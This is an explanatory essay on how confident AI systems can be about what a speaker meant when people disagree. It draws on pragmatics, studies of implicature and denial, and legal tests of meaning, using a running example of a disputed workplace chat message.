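# How confident AI systems should be about what a speaker meant when people disagree

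## What is in dispute when people disagree about what a phrase meant?

An utterance is disputed when its speaker and a hearer, or several hearers, disagree about what it meant. One person may read a remark as an insult while another reads it as a joke or a plain statement. Pointing to the words doesn't settle the disagreement, because both have read the same words. Such disputes belong to pragmatics, the study of meaning in use. They have also become a practical problem for people who build AI systems, because language models are now used to screen posts for abuse, summarize conversations, help people settle quarrels, and interpret for users in private what a colleague or a date probably meant.

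Suppose Ana posts a document in her team's chat, and Ben replies, "Great, thanks for finally sending this." Ana calls the message a public dig. Ben says he was relieved that a supplier's delay was over. Nobody disputes Ben's wording, so the disagreement must be about one of several other things.

### What the two sides can disagree about

Sometimes the problem is the sense of a single word or what it refers to. In *Some sources of misunderstanding in talk-in-interaction*, Schegloff (1987) studied recorded conversations in which a speaker corrects the other person's understanding of a remark. In one, recorded at a civil defense headquarters just after a hurricane, a public relations officer asks which ones are closed and which are open. The chief engineer starts pointing out shelters on a map, but the officer wanted to know about roads. In Ben's message, the problem is the word "finally",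 which marks a long wait but doesn't indicate who caused it.

A second candidate is an implicature, something a speaker conveys without saying it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers, "I have to work." Alan will conclude that she isn't going, but he has to infer this from evidence because she hasn't said it. Barb could have cancelled the implicature by adding that she might be able to leave early. If Ben's message contains a dig, the dig is an implicature (roughly, "you were late"), and Ben could probably have cancelled it with half a sentence about the supplier.

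Sarcasm works in a related way. In *Logic and Conversation*, the 1975 paper behind most later work on implicature, Grice imagines a man whose friend has betrayed a secret to a business rival. The man says "X is a fine friend" to people who know the whole story. They can see that he doesn't believe it, so they look for a related claim he might mean, and the most obvious one is the opposite. People understand a sarcastic "Great, thanks" the same way, but Ben's message is harder to interpret than Grice's example because nothing in the chat rules out that Ben really was pleased. Grice also required that speaker and hearer both have the relevant background and both know or assume that they share it. If Ana didn't know that Ben knew about the supplier, she and Ben were reasoning from different evidence.

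People also dispute which act a speaker performed, such as a joke, a threat, a request or a complaint. In another of Schegloff's recordings, a student asks an old friend whether she found a parking place that morning. The friend, puzzled, asks where, and the student explains that she was kidding. Schegloff noticed that errors about acts often ran in one direction, with listeners taking other kinds of remarks as complaints. A therapist discussing one boy in front of a group, for example, had to add, "I'm not criticizing." We can't conclude from this that Ana has probably read too much into what Ben said, because the recordings contain only misreadings that somebody corrected, and Schegloff allowed that people may leave the opposite error, missing a real complaint, uncorrected.

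People can also disagree about tone, the attitude that comes with the act. On the phone, a fifteen-year-old thanks a friend for a Christmas card just after she hears his mother tell him to. The friend replies, "Yeah, I heard," and he has to thank her again before she treats his thanks as sincere.

Ana and Ben could disagree about one or more of these. Ana might accept that the supplier caused the delay but still find the tone cutting, while Ben might admit the tone was sharp but deny that he blamed her. If a system outputs "hostile, 70%", it is unclear which of these claims the 70% applies to.

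### Three questions that sound like one

Someone who asks what Ben's message to Ana meant may be asking what Ben was trying to convey or do (the speaker's intention), what Ana took him to mean (the hearer's reading), or what a competent reader who knows the context would take him to mean (the reasonable reading). Theorists disagree over which of the three settles the meaning, but the answers can differ whichever theory is right.

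Research on sarcasm shows how the first two can differ. *iSarcasm* (2019), which introduced a dataset of intended sarcasm, points out that an audience may miss sarcasm the author intended or find sarcasm the author didn't intend. Mining reviews for opinions requires knowing what the author intended, while detecting hate speech also requires considering how audiences from different backgrounds may take the words. Outsiders are imperfect judges of what an author has in mind. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared outsiders' emotion labels with the labels that authors gave their own texts. Human annotators and language models both fell short of matching the authors' labels, though the models nearly always did better.

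A particular hearer's reading is also different from the clarity of the text, because it depends partly on the hearer. *Prospective Interpretation Risk* (2026), which deals with messages between language models, points out that a given receiver may resolve an ambiguous message the same way every time, and may regularly misread one that looks perfectly clear.

So each question needs its own probability. Suppose a system has read the whole thread and thinks there is a 30% chance that Ben intended a dig, a 95% chance that Ana sincerely took it as one, and a 60% chance that a reasonable reader would. These figures are consistent, and they need not add up to 100%. Averaging them into one score would discard most of what the system had worked out.

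The separation also shows that a dispute need not involve a misunderstanding. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) defines a misunderstanding as a gap between what the speaker wanted to get across and what the listener took from it that is large enough to change what the listener does, commits to or concludes. The chat log is the same whether Ben felt only relief or meant the dig, but Ana misunderstood him only in the first case. In the second, she understood him and his denial is false.

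### How two readings come apart

Supposing that Ben is telling the truth, where did things go wrong? Abbaschian pulled together accounts of misunderstanding from nine fields, among them conversation analysis, social psychology and communication engineering, and reduced them to eleven mechanisms. Each operates at one of eight points, which Abbaschian calls layers, between the forming of a thought and its repair. Applied to Ben and Ana, they look like this:

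| Layer | Mechanism | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Formation | Intent underspecification | Ben typed before he had settled what he wanted to convey |
| Perspective and common ground | Common-ground overestimation; perspective-taking failure | Ben assumed that everyone knew about the supplier, or knew better and did not stop to think how it would look to Ana |
| Formulation | Encoding ambiguity | "Finally" fits a slow supplier and a slow colleague equally well |
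| Medium | Channel and medium distortion | Text chat strips out voice and face |
| Alignment | Referential misalignment; presupposition mismatch | Ana connected the delay to herself, or took Ben to be assuming a lateness that she does not accept |
| Inference | Pragmatic inference failure; illocutionary force mismatch | Ana inferred blame, or took thanks for a rebuke |
| Relational interpretation | Attributional distortion | Ana put the wording down to contempt and overlooked the circumstances |
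| Recovery | Repair failure | Nobody asked, "Did you mean me?" |

Eight of the eleven usually cause a divergence. Two, the medium and attribution, usually make an existing one worse, and the last determines whether anyone notices and fixes it. Abbaschian states that these are typical roles. In one constructed case, similar to Ben and Ana's, a rushed colleague answers a detailed analysis with a very short text, and the recipient takes the brevity as dismissive. Attribution starts the divergence in this case, because the recipient misreads the colleague's attitude.

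The scheme shows where to look, but not how often each mechanism is to blame. Abbaschian alone coded the nine illustrative dialogues, six of which were constructed or stylized, and nobody has yet tested whether independent coders would agree.

The formal half of the same paper helps to explain why sensible people end up so far apart. Abbaschian treats the hearer's reading as a Bayesian inference, which in simplified form is

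p(meaning | words) ∝ p(words | meaning) × p(meaning).

The first term on the right is how likely these words would be if the speaker meant this, and the second is how likely that meaning seemed beforehand. Suppose Ben is three times as likely to write this sentence when he intends a dig as when he is only relieved. An outsider who thinks Ben rarely takes digs at people, and so starts with a 10% chance that he meant one, ends at 25%. Ana, who remembers two bad meetings with him, starts at 50% and ends at 75%. They agree about the language but reach opposite conclusions about what Ben meant. Abbaschian also notes that a hearer can be very sure of the wrong meaning, or unsure and still act on the right one.

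### Confidence, and two sources of doubt

It is hard to say from a single message whether 25% or 75% is the better figure. Over many messages, one can check calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the judgment is right. If a system marks 100 messages as "70% likely to be an intended dig", it is well calibrated at that level if 70 of them were intended as digs, and overconfident if only 50 were.

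To check whether a system's confidence is calibrated, we have to decide what counts as a right answer. Suppose a system gives each of 100 messages a 70% chance of being a dig. If the senders meant 50 of them as digs but the recipients took 70 that way, the system is overconfident about what the senders intended and exactly right about how the recipients read them. Good calibration is also not enough to make a system useful. If half of all messages are digs, a system that answers "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which messages are digs. Calibration is harder to measure when the readers themselves disagree.

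Some of the doubt behind these figures would disappear with more context. A system that has not seen the emails about the supplier is missing information that exists. Engineers call this epistemic uncertainty, as opposed to aleatoric uncertainty, which more information cannot reduce. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, where extra context cannot raise the chance of a correct guess above 50%.

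Philosophers of language have good reasons to think that a speaker may have meant nothing definite about the detail in dispute. Buchanan (2024), in *Underspecification and Communication*, discusses someone on a beach who watches a group of surfers and remarks, "Those guys are good." The speaker may have no definite intention that settles whether the fifth surfer is Zeke or Sid, but the remark still succeeds. Schiffer (2017), in *Gricean Semantics and Vague Speaker-Meaning*, holds that virtually every utterance is vague. A man in a park who tells a woman calling for Billy that "a boy was here a little while ago" has told her something, though he didn't mean any exact number of minutes.

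Both philosophers are writing about the content of statements, but it seems fair to extend their point to attitudes. Ben may have been relieved about the supplier and a bit annoyed with Ana without ever deciding which he was expressing. Abbaschian's evidence for such unsettled intentions comes mostly from speech, where the typical gap between turns is under 300 milliseconds but planning even a one-word reply takes at least 600, so people begin speaking before they have finished thinking. Chat gives people more time, though many don't use it. If Ben never decided, a 50/50 split between "dig" and "relief" misdescribes the case, because it implies there is a hidden fact about which one he meant. A better output would allow for a third possibility, that he had settled on neither.

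Separating the two is useful in practice because they call for different responses. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking for clarification or abstaining when the input is ambiguous, and hedging or looking things up when the model lacks knowledge. Its method asks a model to list the possible interpretations of an input, merges those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the probability is spread across the rest. It ignores the answer each interpretation would lead to, partly because two interpretations can lead to the same answer now but different answers later. For example, "You're welcome" suits both readings of Ben's message, and the difference shows only when Ana complains to her manager. On three benchmarks of ambiguous questions and requests, the method separated ambiguous from clear inputs slightly better than methods that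 compare answers (63.3 against 60.9, where guessing scores 50), though the benchmark material is much less contentious than a workplace quarrel.

The line between the two kinds of doubt also moves in conversation. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that doubt about an underspecified request looks irreducible only until the system asks a question, and that doubt from missing knowledge can turn out to be irreducible if looking things up doesn't help. So whether the doubt about Ben is reducible depends partly on whether anyone can ask him.

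### Four jobs for an AI system

What an AI system needs to determine depends on its job. An automated moderator typically receives the message, perhaps with a user's report and some of the thread, and has to choose between leaving the message up, acting against it, and escalating it to a human reviewer. Whether it needs to determine Ben's intention or the reasonable reading depends on the rule it enforces. His intention decides whether he broke a ban on deliberate harassment, while the reasonable reading matters more for a ban on demeaning language.

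A summarizer usually has the whole thread but no sign that anyone objected. Its choice of verb can commit the summary to one reading: "Ben thanked Ana for the document" or "Ben complained that the document was late." A manager who reads only the summary will not know there was another reading. Abbaschian describes a similar failure with an imagined message from a head of state to a defense ministry. The AI summary leaves out the message's hedges, and the minister takes their absence as a sign of urgency. This example is inferred from the taxonomy, not observed in a deployed system, but the mechanism is plausible.

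The mediator is better placed than the others because it hears from both Ben and Ana, can question each of them, and can treat his intention and her reading as separate facts that may both be true. It must decide how to describe the message to two people who will each notice a slanted word.

A private adviser hears from only one of the people involved. Ana pastes in Ben's message and asks what he meant. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Did They Mean?* that the evidence in such cases often does not determine a single answer when the user asks. The adviser can ask Ana what happened before the message, but it can't ask Ben. It has only her account, which may leave things out, and its answer may shape what she says to him the next morning.

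## Who settles what was meant: the speaker, the hearer or a reasonable reader?

Suppose the adviser could ask Ben what he meant, and Ben answered honestly. Whether his answer would settle the matter depends on what meaning is, and theorists have defended four views. The meaning could lie in the speaker's intention, in what the words commit the speaker to, in what the two parties work out between them, or partly in what the hearer took from the message.

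### The speaker's intention

In *Meaning*, Grice (1957) concluded that speakers mean something when they intend to produce an effect in an audience, and intend the audience's recognition of that intention to help produce it. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to believe something, but he doesn't mean anything by leaving it, because he hopes nobody will notice his intention. Being open about the intention isn't enough either. Someone who shows a husband a photograph of his wife with another man only lets him know something, because the photograph would have worked just as well if the husband had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene meets the definition, because it will convince the husband only if he realizes that the artist is trying to tell him something.

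Insults fit this definition well. Grice remarked that if his college stopped his salary altogether, he would accuse it of ruining him, but if it took off two shillings and sixpence, he might accuse it of insulting him. The small cut hurts only because he recognizes what the college intends by it.

On this view, Ben's message meant blame only if he wanted Ana or the team to realize that he was blaming her, so irritation that slipped out doesn't count. Grice treats a spontaneous frown as a natural sign of displeasure, as spots are a sign of measles, and says that people mean something by a frown only when they use it to convey displeasure. So even if Ana is right that Ben was annoyed with her, he may not have meant to tell her so.

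Relevance theory, which Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson founded, keeps the focus on the speaker's intention and tries to explain how hearers recover it. According to Elder's *Pragmatic Inference* (2024), the theory holds that hearers assume a remark is worth their attention and look for the interpretation that gives them the most for the least effort. Sperber and Wilson also made implying a matter of degree. For example, a woman who is asked whether she would drive a Mercedes replies that she wouldn't drive any expensive car. She strongly implies that she wouldn't drive a Mercedes. She may also be hinting that she dislikes displays of wealth, but a hearer who draws that conclusion takes on some of the responsibility for it. If Ben's message implies "you were late" at all, the implication is probably closer to the hint about wealth.

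The main objection to letting the speaker settle what was meant is that nobody has direct access to another person's intentions. Mosegaard-Hansen and Terkourafi (2023), in *We need to talk about Hearer's Meaning!*, argue that since no one can independently verify a speaker's sincerity, statements about a speaker's intention are really about somebody's assumptions. They add that some cultures forbid people to interpret words by guessing at intentions, and people there still communicate well.

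Defenders can reply that a fact may exist even if it is hard to check. Harris (2019), in *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, describes recognizing intentions as ordinary mindreading, in which people infer what others want from what they do. The intention view also makes sense of misunderstanding. In one of Harris's examples, someone describes the local bylaws by saying "you mustn't park here", and the listener takes it as an order. To say that the listener got it wrong, we need to know what the speaker was doing. This seems a good answer to the objection, but it leaves a problem for anyone building an AI system, because a judgment about Ben's intention can be correct even if no one can ever show that it is.

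### What the words commit the speaker to

A bridge player who says "Redouble" has redoubled, whatever she had in mind. Commitment theorists take a similar view of ordinary talk. In the version that the philosopher Bart Geurts defends and Harris criticizes, a commitment links a speaker, a hearer and a proposition, and the speaker can have it without realizing it. The speaker has a duty to the hearer to act as though the proposition is true, and the hearer may rely on it and hold the speaker responsible if it turns out false.

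The argument for this view is roughly that people talk to coordinate what they do, and to coordinate they have to be able to rely on each other's words, because they can't rely on thoughts they can't see. So speakers should answer for what their words license others to conclude. Elder describes a constructed case in which Andrea, whose thesis is due in three days, asks Jen to check her writing. Jen answers, "I have some free time tomorrow," and returns the draft a day after the deadline. Jen may never have intended to promise anything, but Andrea has a fair complaint. In the study that used this and similar cases, how far people held a speaker to a promise depended more on how much the hearer was relying on it than on whether the speaker had made it explicitly.

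The account covers implicatures too. Roughly, Ben is committed to an implied claim if he couldn't have been talking cooperatively without being committed to it, and he did nothing to keep it out of the conversation. His "finally" commits him to the claim that the wait was long. It doesn't obviously commit him to the wait being Ana's fault, because a cooperative speaker who was thinking of the supplier could have written the same sentence. But this defense depends on what the team knew. If nobody else in the chat had heard about the supplier, they had no innocent explanation, and Ben didn't give them one.

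Harris objects that commitments matter only because people act on them. Suppose a speaker commits to one thing, and both parties come to believe, through a shared delusion, that it was the opposite. On Geurts's account the original commitment can still stand, but it no longer affects what either of them does. Geurts also requires the hearer to accept a speech act before it counts as performed, so the account can hardly allow for a hearer who mistakes one speech act for another.

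Elder takes these objections seriously but sees an advantage in how the account explains why a hearer can fairly hold someone to a meaning they didn't intend, and why the speaker may then try to disown it. The account therefore seems stronger as a theory of responsibility than of what Ben was trying to communicate. It also relies on a community's norms to determine what a hearer may take the words to mean, and Elder notes that people from different backgrounds can disagree about those norms. A reasonable reader on Ben's team may therefore reach a different answer from a reasonable stranger.

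### What the two parties work out

Elder and Haugh (2018), in *The interactional achievement of speaker meaning*, think that looking at a single utterance is often not enough. In the three-part process they describe, a speaker first says something, which gives others grounds to infer how she expects them to understand it. The hearer's reply then shows how he has understood it. Finally, the speaker's next turn confirms his understanding, corrects it or goes along with it. In their sense, what she meant is the meaning the two of them end up acting on.

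In one recorded dialogue, a researcher named Mike is visiting Mary, his old music teacher, and they are eating biscuits. Mary says that she hasn't got him a plate, but there's one in the cupboard if he wants one. This could be an offer, or a request that he fetch a plate for himself, for her or for both of them. Mike takes it as an offer and declines, saying he should be okay. Mary cuts in with "you alright?", which suggests that something about his answer wasn't right. Mike then asks whether she wants one, now treating her first remark as a request for herself. Mary starts to say yes, breaks off, and says that it's less messy, a reason that applies to both of them. Mike says okay and gets two plates while she tells him which shelf they are on.

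By the sixth turn, the speakers have settled that Mary was asking for plates for both of them. Elder and Haugh point out that nobody can tell whether she wanted this from the start. She may have been making a simple offer and changed her mind when she saw the crumbs. Their model includes her private expectation when she spoke, but they decline to infer it from how the conversation ended.

On this account, Ben's message is only the first turn. If Ana asks, "Are you saying I was late?" and accepts his answer about the supplier, they have settled on relief as the meaning, even if Ben privately meant a dig. If he answers, "Well, you were," they will probably settle on the dig, even if he hadn't thought of it before. If Ana goes straight to her manager, they haven't settled on anything. That is awkward for a theory of disputed utterances, because the parties to a dispute have not agreed.

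A more serious worry concerns power. Elder reviews work by the philosopher Rebecca Kukla, who argues that when men treat a female boss's order as a request, they can turn it into one. The philosopher Claudia Bianchi replies that speakers would then fail to do what they intended merely because their hearers were inattentive or biased. If a man treats a woman's refusal of sex as an invitation, she has still refused. Bianchi would ask how a "competent, attentive, and unbiased addressee" would take the woman's words.

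Elder and Haugh's partial answer is that the speaker gets another turn and can use it to reject a bad interpretation. Elder (2019), in *Negotiating What Is Said in the Face of Miscommunication*, also requires the agreed meaning to be compatible with the speaker's wider goal in the conversation. But another turn helps only speakers who feel free to correct the hearer, and a junior employee may not correct a manager's misreading.

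The model has limits that matter for AI. Elder and Haugh restrict it to the main message of an utterance and leave out weak hints and effects on politeness, and a dig may well be one of these. They also note that overhearers can't test their understanding by replying, which applies to an automated moderator that reads Ben's message.

### A separate place for the hearer's meaning

Mosegaard-Hansen and Terkourafi argue that a theory of communication needs a hearer's meaning distinct from the speaker's, because the hearer's interpretation is what has practical consequences. They define hearer's meaning as what the hearer takes, or claims to take, the speaker to have said and implied, plus any further conclusions for which the hearer holds the speaker accountable.

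They propose seven sources for it:

- what kind of exchange the hearer thinks this is
- what the hearer thinks the words conventionally mean
- where the remark comes in the conversation
- who the hearer takes the speaker to be
- the hearer's relationship with the speaker
- the hearer's relationships with third parties
- the hearer's assumptions, if any, about the speaker's intentions

They compare these to knobs on a dashboard, which a hearer can turn up or down. Ana's two bad meetings with Ben turn up the fifth, and the watching team turns up the sixth. The seventh has no special status, and they suspect it may be redundant because people infer intentions from the other six.

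Their evidence comes from a long Twitter thread. A man named Mike (not the Mike in the biscuit example) joins an argument by asking "what on earth is happening in this thread?" Another user takes this as a put-down. Mike protests that it's an innocent phrase where he comes from. The other man, who is Irish, says he knows the phrase and that Mike was not politely asking for clarification. Mike's explanation of what he meant does little to protect him, and after more quarrels like this one he suspends his account.

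Mosegaard-Hansen and Terkourafi deny that a hearer can give anyone's words any meaning. The first three sources rest on convention or regular usage, and people who expect to meet again have reason to be careful. Those limits rule out absurd interpretations but not prejudiced ones, so Bianchi's worry remains. Mosegaard-Hansen and Terkourafi also chose the thread as an illustration because it showed all seven sources at once, so it isn't evidence of how often intentions come last.

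Their objection to relying on speakers' intentions also applies to hearers' beliefs, which they concede analysts can't access any more directly. Ana could exaggerate her hurt just as Ben could lie about his relief. Still, it is easy to accept the modest form of their claim, that Ana's reading is a fact about the dispute even if she is wrong about what Ben meant.

### The gym membership

*Microaggression or misunderstanding* (Elder, 2021) examines a harder kind of case. A microaggression is, roughly, a remark or other communicative act that puts someone down by targeting an aspect of their social identity. In a scene from the film comedy *Knocked Up*, Alison is about to move to an on-camera job, and her boss Jack tells her she will get some things other staff don't, such as gym membership. She asks whether he wants her to lose weight. Jack laughs and says no. His assistant Jill adds that they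 can't legally ask her to do that, which suggests they would if they could. Jack insists that they didn't say "lose weight" and proposes "tighter". By the end, Jill tells Alison to weigh herself, subtract twenty and weigh that much.

On the intention view, if Jack wanted Alison to catch the hint, he meant that she should lose weight, and his denial was false. On the commitment view, his first remark alone commits him to little more than a gym membership. The inference that she should lose weight is easy to draw, though, and his talk of "tighter" makes it harder to disown. For Elder and Haugh, the meaning is unsettled when Jack first denies it and much more settled once Jill has put the request on record. Alison's reading is clear from her first question and doesn't need Jack's agreement.

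But none of these verdicts settles whether the remark was a microaggression. Elder attributes the offense to a background assumption about how women on screen should look. Alison doesn't need that assumption to connect the gym with losing weight, and Jack doesn't have to intend to communicate it. He could deny the assumption even after Jill has made the request explicit.

This is why Elder rejects the choice between "microaggression" and "misunderstanding". Someone who calls a name "unusual" may sincerely mean a compliment. A hearer who thinks the insult was deliberate has then misunderstood, but the remark may still reflect a prejudice. Other remarks are insensitive without reflecting prejudice, and some are harmless and misread. A system that has to pick one label will get the mixed cases wrong, so it needs separate probabilities that the speaker meant to insult and that the remark reflects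 a prejudice. Ben, too, could have meant no dig and still have written "finally" because he expects less of colleagues like Ana.

### When speakers don't know what they meant

So far Ben has had an intention and known what it was. Grice didn't think that intentions had to be conscious plans. He wrote that a plan stated in advance is strong but not conclusive evidence, because a speaker who announces an unfamiliar use of a phrase may slip back into the familiar one. An explanation given afterwards can also be wrong, particularly when one answer is more comfortable than the other. An author label is therefore evidence of an intention, but it can be mistaken.

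A speaker's intention can also be open-ended. In a passage of *Logic and Conversation* that Elder builds on, Grice observed that several explanations of a remark may fit equally well, and that what the speaker implies is then an open-ended "this or that or the other". Some speakers leave their meaning open on purpose. Someone who asks "Would you like a coffee or...?" lets the hearer decline, ask for tea or suggest something else, without necessarily having any of these in mind.

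Jokes make this harder. In another dialogue from Elder and Haugh, Emma is explaining acupuncture to Chris, who has been skeptical about it, and he asks, "can you fix patellar tendonitis?" with a soft laugh. He might want information or treatment for his own knee, or he might be teasing her. More than a minute later he asks for her card, so by then he is interested in treatment. They never discuss whether he was also teasing her, and he may have been doing both.

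Intentions change as well. Elder recounts that the psychologist Herbert Clark once ordered English breakfast tea, and when the server asked, "That was Earl Grey?", Clark said "Right." He had meant English breakfast and then changed his mind. If Ben explains himself on Tuesday, he may honestly describe an attitude he formed after Ana complained on Monday.

A system should therefore consider what Ben intended when he sent the message, and allow that he may have meant both the thanks and the dig.

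### Two courts, two tests

Courts use different tests of meaning for different purposes. In *Frigaliment v. B.N.S.* (1960), a federal court in New York considered what "chicken" meant in two contracts. A Swiss buyer had ordered frozen chicken, and some of the heavier birds it received were older ones fit only for stewing. The buyer argued that "chicken" meant young birds for broiling or frying. Judge Henry Friendly looked at dictionaries, trade usage, government regulations and market prices, and ruled that the buyer had failed to prove the narrower sense. The seller had believed that stewing birds would do, but Friendly wrote that this belief would not have mattered if it hadn't matched an objective meaning of the word. This approach is close to the commitment view, and it suits contracts because traders have to rely on what the other side wrote.

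The defendant in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met. Colorado convicted him under a test of whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The US Supreme Court held that, to convict, prosecutors must also show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence. Whether a message is a threat still depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it. The speaker's state of mind affects whether the government may punish him, partly because people who fear prosecution for a misunderstanding may avoid saying things they have a right to say.

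Ben would have been reckless if he noticed that "finally" might sting and sent the message anyway. He could have done that without wanting anyone to feel blamed, so recklessness isn't the same as the intention Grice describes.

### What would make a probability correct

Suppose that Ben meant only relief, that Ana took his message as a dig, that most of the team would have done the same, and that the two of them haven't spoken since. An AI system gives a probability that "Ben's message was a dig at Ana." Whether that claim is true depends on the position:

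| Position | What would make the claim true | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's intention | Ben wanted readers to recognize that he was blaming Ana | False |
| Commitment | Given what the team knew, his words licensed the conclusion that he was blaming her | Probably true |
| Joint achievement | Ben and Ana come to treat the message as blame | Not settled yet |
| Hearer's meaning | Ana took the message as blame | True of Ana, perhaps not of a teammate |

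Haugh (2013), in *Speaker meaning and accountability in interaction*, concluded that it was still unclear whether the intention view could be reconciled with a view based on what speakers must answer for. People building a system don't have to wait for an answer, as long as they pick the fact that suits the system's job. If they pick the fact in the second row, they must also decide which readers count as reasonable.

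The third row is unusual because its probability is a forecast, and the system may affect the outcome. If a system advising Ana privately tells her that Ben was probably having a dig at her, she may confront him as though he had been. An irritated reply from Ben could then settle that the remark was a dig.

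## How much should a speaker's denial count?

Ben says he meant the supplier. He can always say so, because nothing he typed contradicts it. Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves, and a denial is roughly a late cancellation. But being able to deny something doesn't make the denial believable. If a man invites his date upstairs to see his etchings and later insists that was all he had in mind, few people will believe him.

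### What a denial asks the hearer to do

Mazzarella (2021), in *I didn't mean to suggest anything like that!*, explains the difference by what a denial leaves the hearer to do. A full denial has two parts, "I didn't mean that" and "I only meant this". The second part requires the hearer to reinterpret the words with different background assumptions. The man with the etchings wants his date to drop the assumption that an invitation upstairs is an invitation to sex. A fundraiser who told someone he was counting on her to "show leadership" in a campaign can add an assumption by saying that volunteering would have counted too. A driver who asked a police officer whether they could take care of the ticket on the spot can replace one by explaining that he hoped to pay the fine electronically.

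A denial is plausible only if the words would still have a point in the context the speaker now claims. In Grice's example, a referee for a philosophy job writes only that the candidate has excellent English and attends tutorials regularly. If the referee denies suggesting that the candidate is a poor philosopher, the letter no longer contains anything the hiring committee wanted to know. The same remark would be easier to explain away in casual conversation, because people don't expect casual conversation to settle an appointment.

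The hearer must also have been able to reach the new assumptions without much more effort than the original interpretation took. Mazzarella borrows a case from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, in which an estate agent tells a couple from a racial minority that they might feel more comfortable in a "transitional" neighborhood. When accused of bigotry, she says she meant that the local families all have young children and the couple might not find many people to socialize with. If the couple had been thinking more about neighbors than about shopping, that explanation is easier to accept than one about a shortage of boutiques.

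How believable a denial is also depends on the listener. Suppose someone says "Steve is meeting a woman tonight" and later claims to have meant only that Steve was busy. The claim is plausible if the listener was a flatmate who hardly knows Steve, but much harder to believe if it was Gina, who is widely known to be in love with him.

If Ben said "I only meant thanks", he would not explain why he wrote "finally". The supplier's delay explains the word, and the team could easily think of that explanation if they knew about the delay. It also helps Ben that any dig in his message was a weak implicature. The thanks make sense without it, so he can offer several innocent contexts.

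Mazzarella deliberately leaves out how honest the speaker generally is. We can therefore use the account to judge how well a denial fits the words, but not how likely it is to be true. A careful speaker can word an intended insult so that a later denial sounds plausible.

### Belief and blame

*Communication and deniability* (Bonalumi and colleagues, 2022) uses four short stories to test how people react to denials. In one of them, Thelma asks Tommy where he has been, and he answers, "Sorry, I went to the laundry room." Friends later tell her that he spent the afternoon with Sara, a new student. In some versions Tommy and Thelma are a couple, which gives him a motive to mislead her, and in others they are siblings. In some versions Thelma also confronts him, and he replies that he never said he was doing his laundry and only meant that he was helping Sara with the washing machine.

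In the first experiment, 507 people each read one version of one story and rated from 1 to 6 how much they would blame the speaker for misleading them. When the speaker didn't deny anything, a motive to mislead raised the odds of a higher rating by a factor of 1.86 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 2.91). When the speaker did deny it, the estimates imply a factor of only about 1.1. The difference between these factors was not significant, and the experiment was too imprecise to establish whether it was real. The denial itself had no significant effect (odds ratio 1.25, p = 0.32), but this doesn't show that denials never affect blame.

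The second experiment asked 752 people what the speaker had meant. They chose from five answers, ranging from "clearly" doing his laundry to "clearly" helping Sara, with "unclear" in the middle. This time the denial made a large difference (chi-squared 38.06, p < 0.001), shifting answers towards the speaker's own explanation. The motive had no detectable effect (p = 0.71), and the denial had about the same effect whether or not the speaker had a motive (p = 0.93 for the interaction). People also revised their interpretation when they merely learned that the speaker hadn't been doing what they first took him to mean (chi-squared 28.59, p < 0.001), although Tommy would also have been absent from the washing machines if he had lied.

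A denial changed what people said Tommy meant, but didn't measurably change how much they blamed him. Bonalumi and colleagues had expected blame to change too. They suspect that some participants were thinking about whether they could win an argument with Tommy, who can always claim to know his own mind best. If so, a denial changes what people privately believe less than the second experiment's results indicate. They concede that their design can't distinguish what participants believed from what they thought they could defend in an argument. The stories are also about misleading statements of fact, and people may be less forgiving about insults.

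These results are a poor model for an AI system to copy. A speaker's motives are evidence about what he was doing, and a system that accepts denials equally readily from people with and without a reason to mislead ignores that evidence.

### Is implying something safer than saying it?

Hall and Mazzarella (2023), in *Pragmatic inference, levels of meaning and speaker accountability*, asked participants to imagine running an advertising agency and asking two assistants whether they can hold a focus group before a deadline. One writes, "You have enough time to organize a focus group," and the other writes, "A focus group is a good idea." The deadline turns out to be the next morning, so both have misled their boss. Participants then chose which assistant to ask for advice about a kindergarten. Across six stories of this kind, 28 of 38 people (74%) picked the assistant who had only implied the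 false claim.

Hall and Mazzarella counted only participants who agreed that he had meant there was time, which removed more than half of the original sample. These participants still held it against him less, so their leniency didn't come from doubt about what he meant.

In a second study, the assistants had a reason to deceive. When one wrote "Marie is ready" and left the boss to fill in "for the interview", 79% of participants preferred a colleague who had only implied that she was prepared, and 79% also preferred a colleague who had stated the whole falsehood. Hall and Mazzarella hadn't predicted the second result, and suggest tentatively that people suspected the first assistant of leaving himself a way out. When the assistant's sentence was already complete without the extra meaning, participants showed no clear preference between him and a colleague who had only implied the falsehood.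 Being indirect therefore seems to protect speakers in some cases and make them look evasive in others.

A 2023 experiment with 387 participants combined indirect wording with actual denials. In each story, a speaker broke a commitment he had conveyed without fully stating it. For example, Elliot is working in a bar and says, "I'll finish this cocktail and change the keg." His colleague takes him to mean that he will do them in that order. His words convey the order strongly if many customers are waiting, because the order then matters, and weakly if the bar is quiet.

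Denials reduced blame when the speaker had conveyed the commitment weakly. They also reduced it for implicatures, which depend entirely on context, but not for meanings people read into particular words, such as hearing "and" as "and then". The stories about implicatures had different subjects from the others, which may account for some of this difference. When the commitment was both strong and closely tied to the words, estimated blame was higher after a denial. The effect of strength fits Mazzarella's account and may help explain why the 2022 experiment, which didn't vary strength, found no overall effect of denials on blame.

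A speaker can also be held to a promise they only implied. *Commitment and communication* (Bonalumi, Scott-Phillips and colleagues, 2020) found that the hearer's reliance mattered more than explicit wording, as in the case of Jen and Andrea's thesis. Ana wasn't relying on Ben's message in this way, so the strength of the implication is probably a better guide to her case.

### Deniability when everybody knows

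A driver caught doing 50 in a 30 zone mentions that he has plenty of cash and asks the officer, "Is there any way that we could settle this right now?" Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, cites research by the psychologists James Lee and Steven Pinker in which most people said there was a 99% chance that a similar remark was a bribe. Yet the officer would have trouble holding the driver responsible for offering a bribe.

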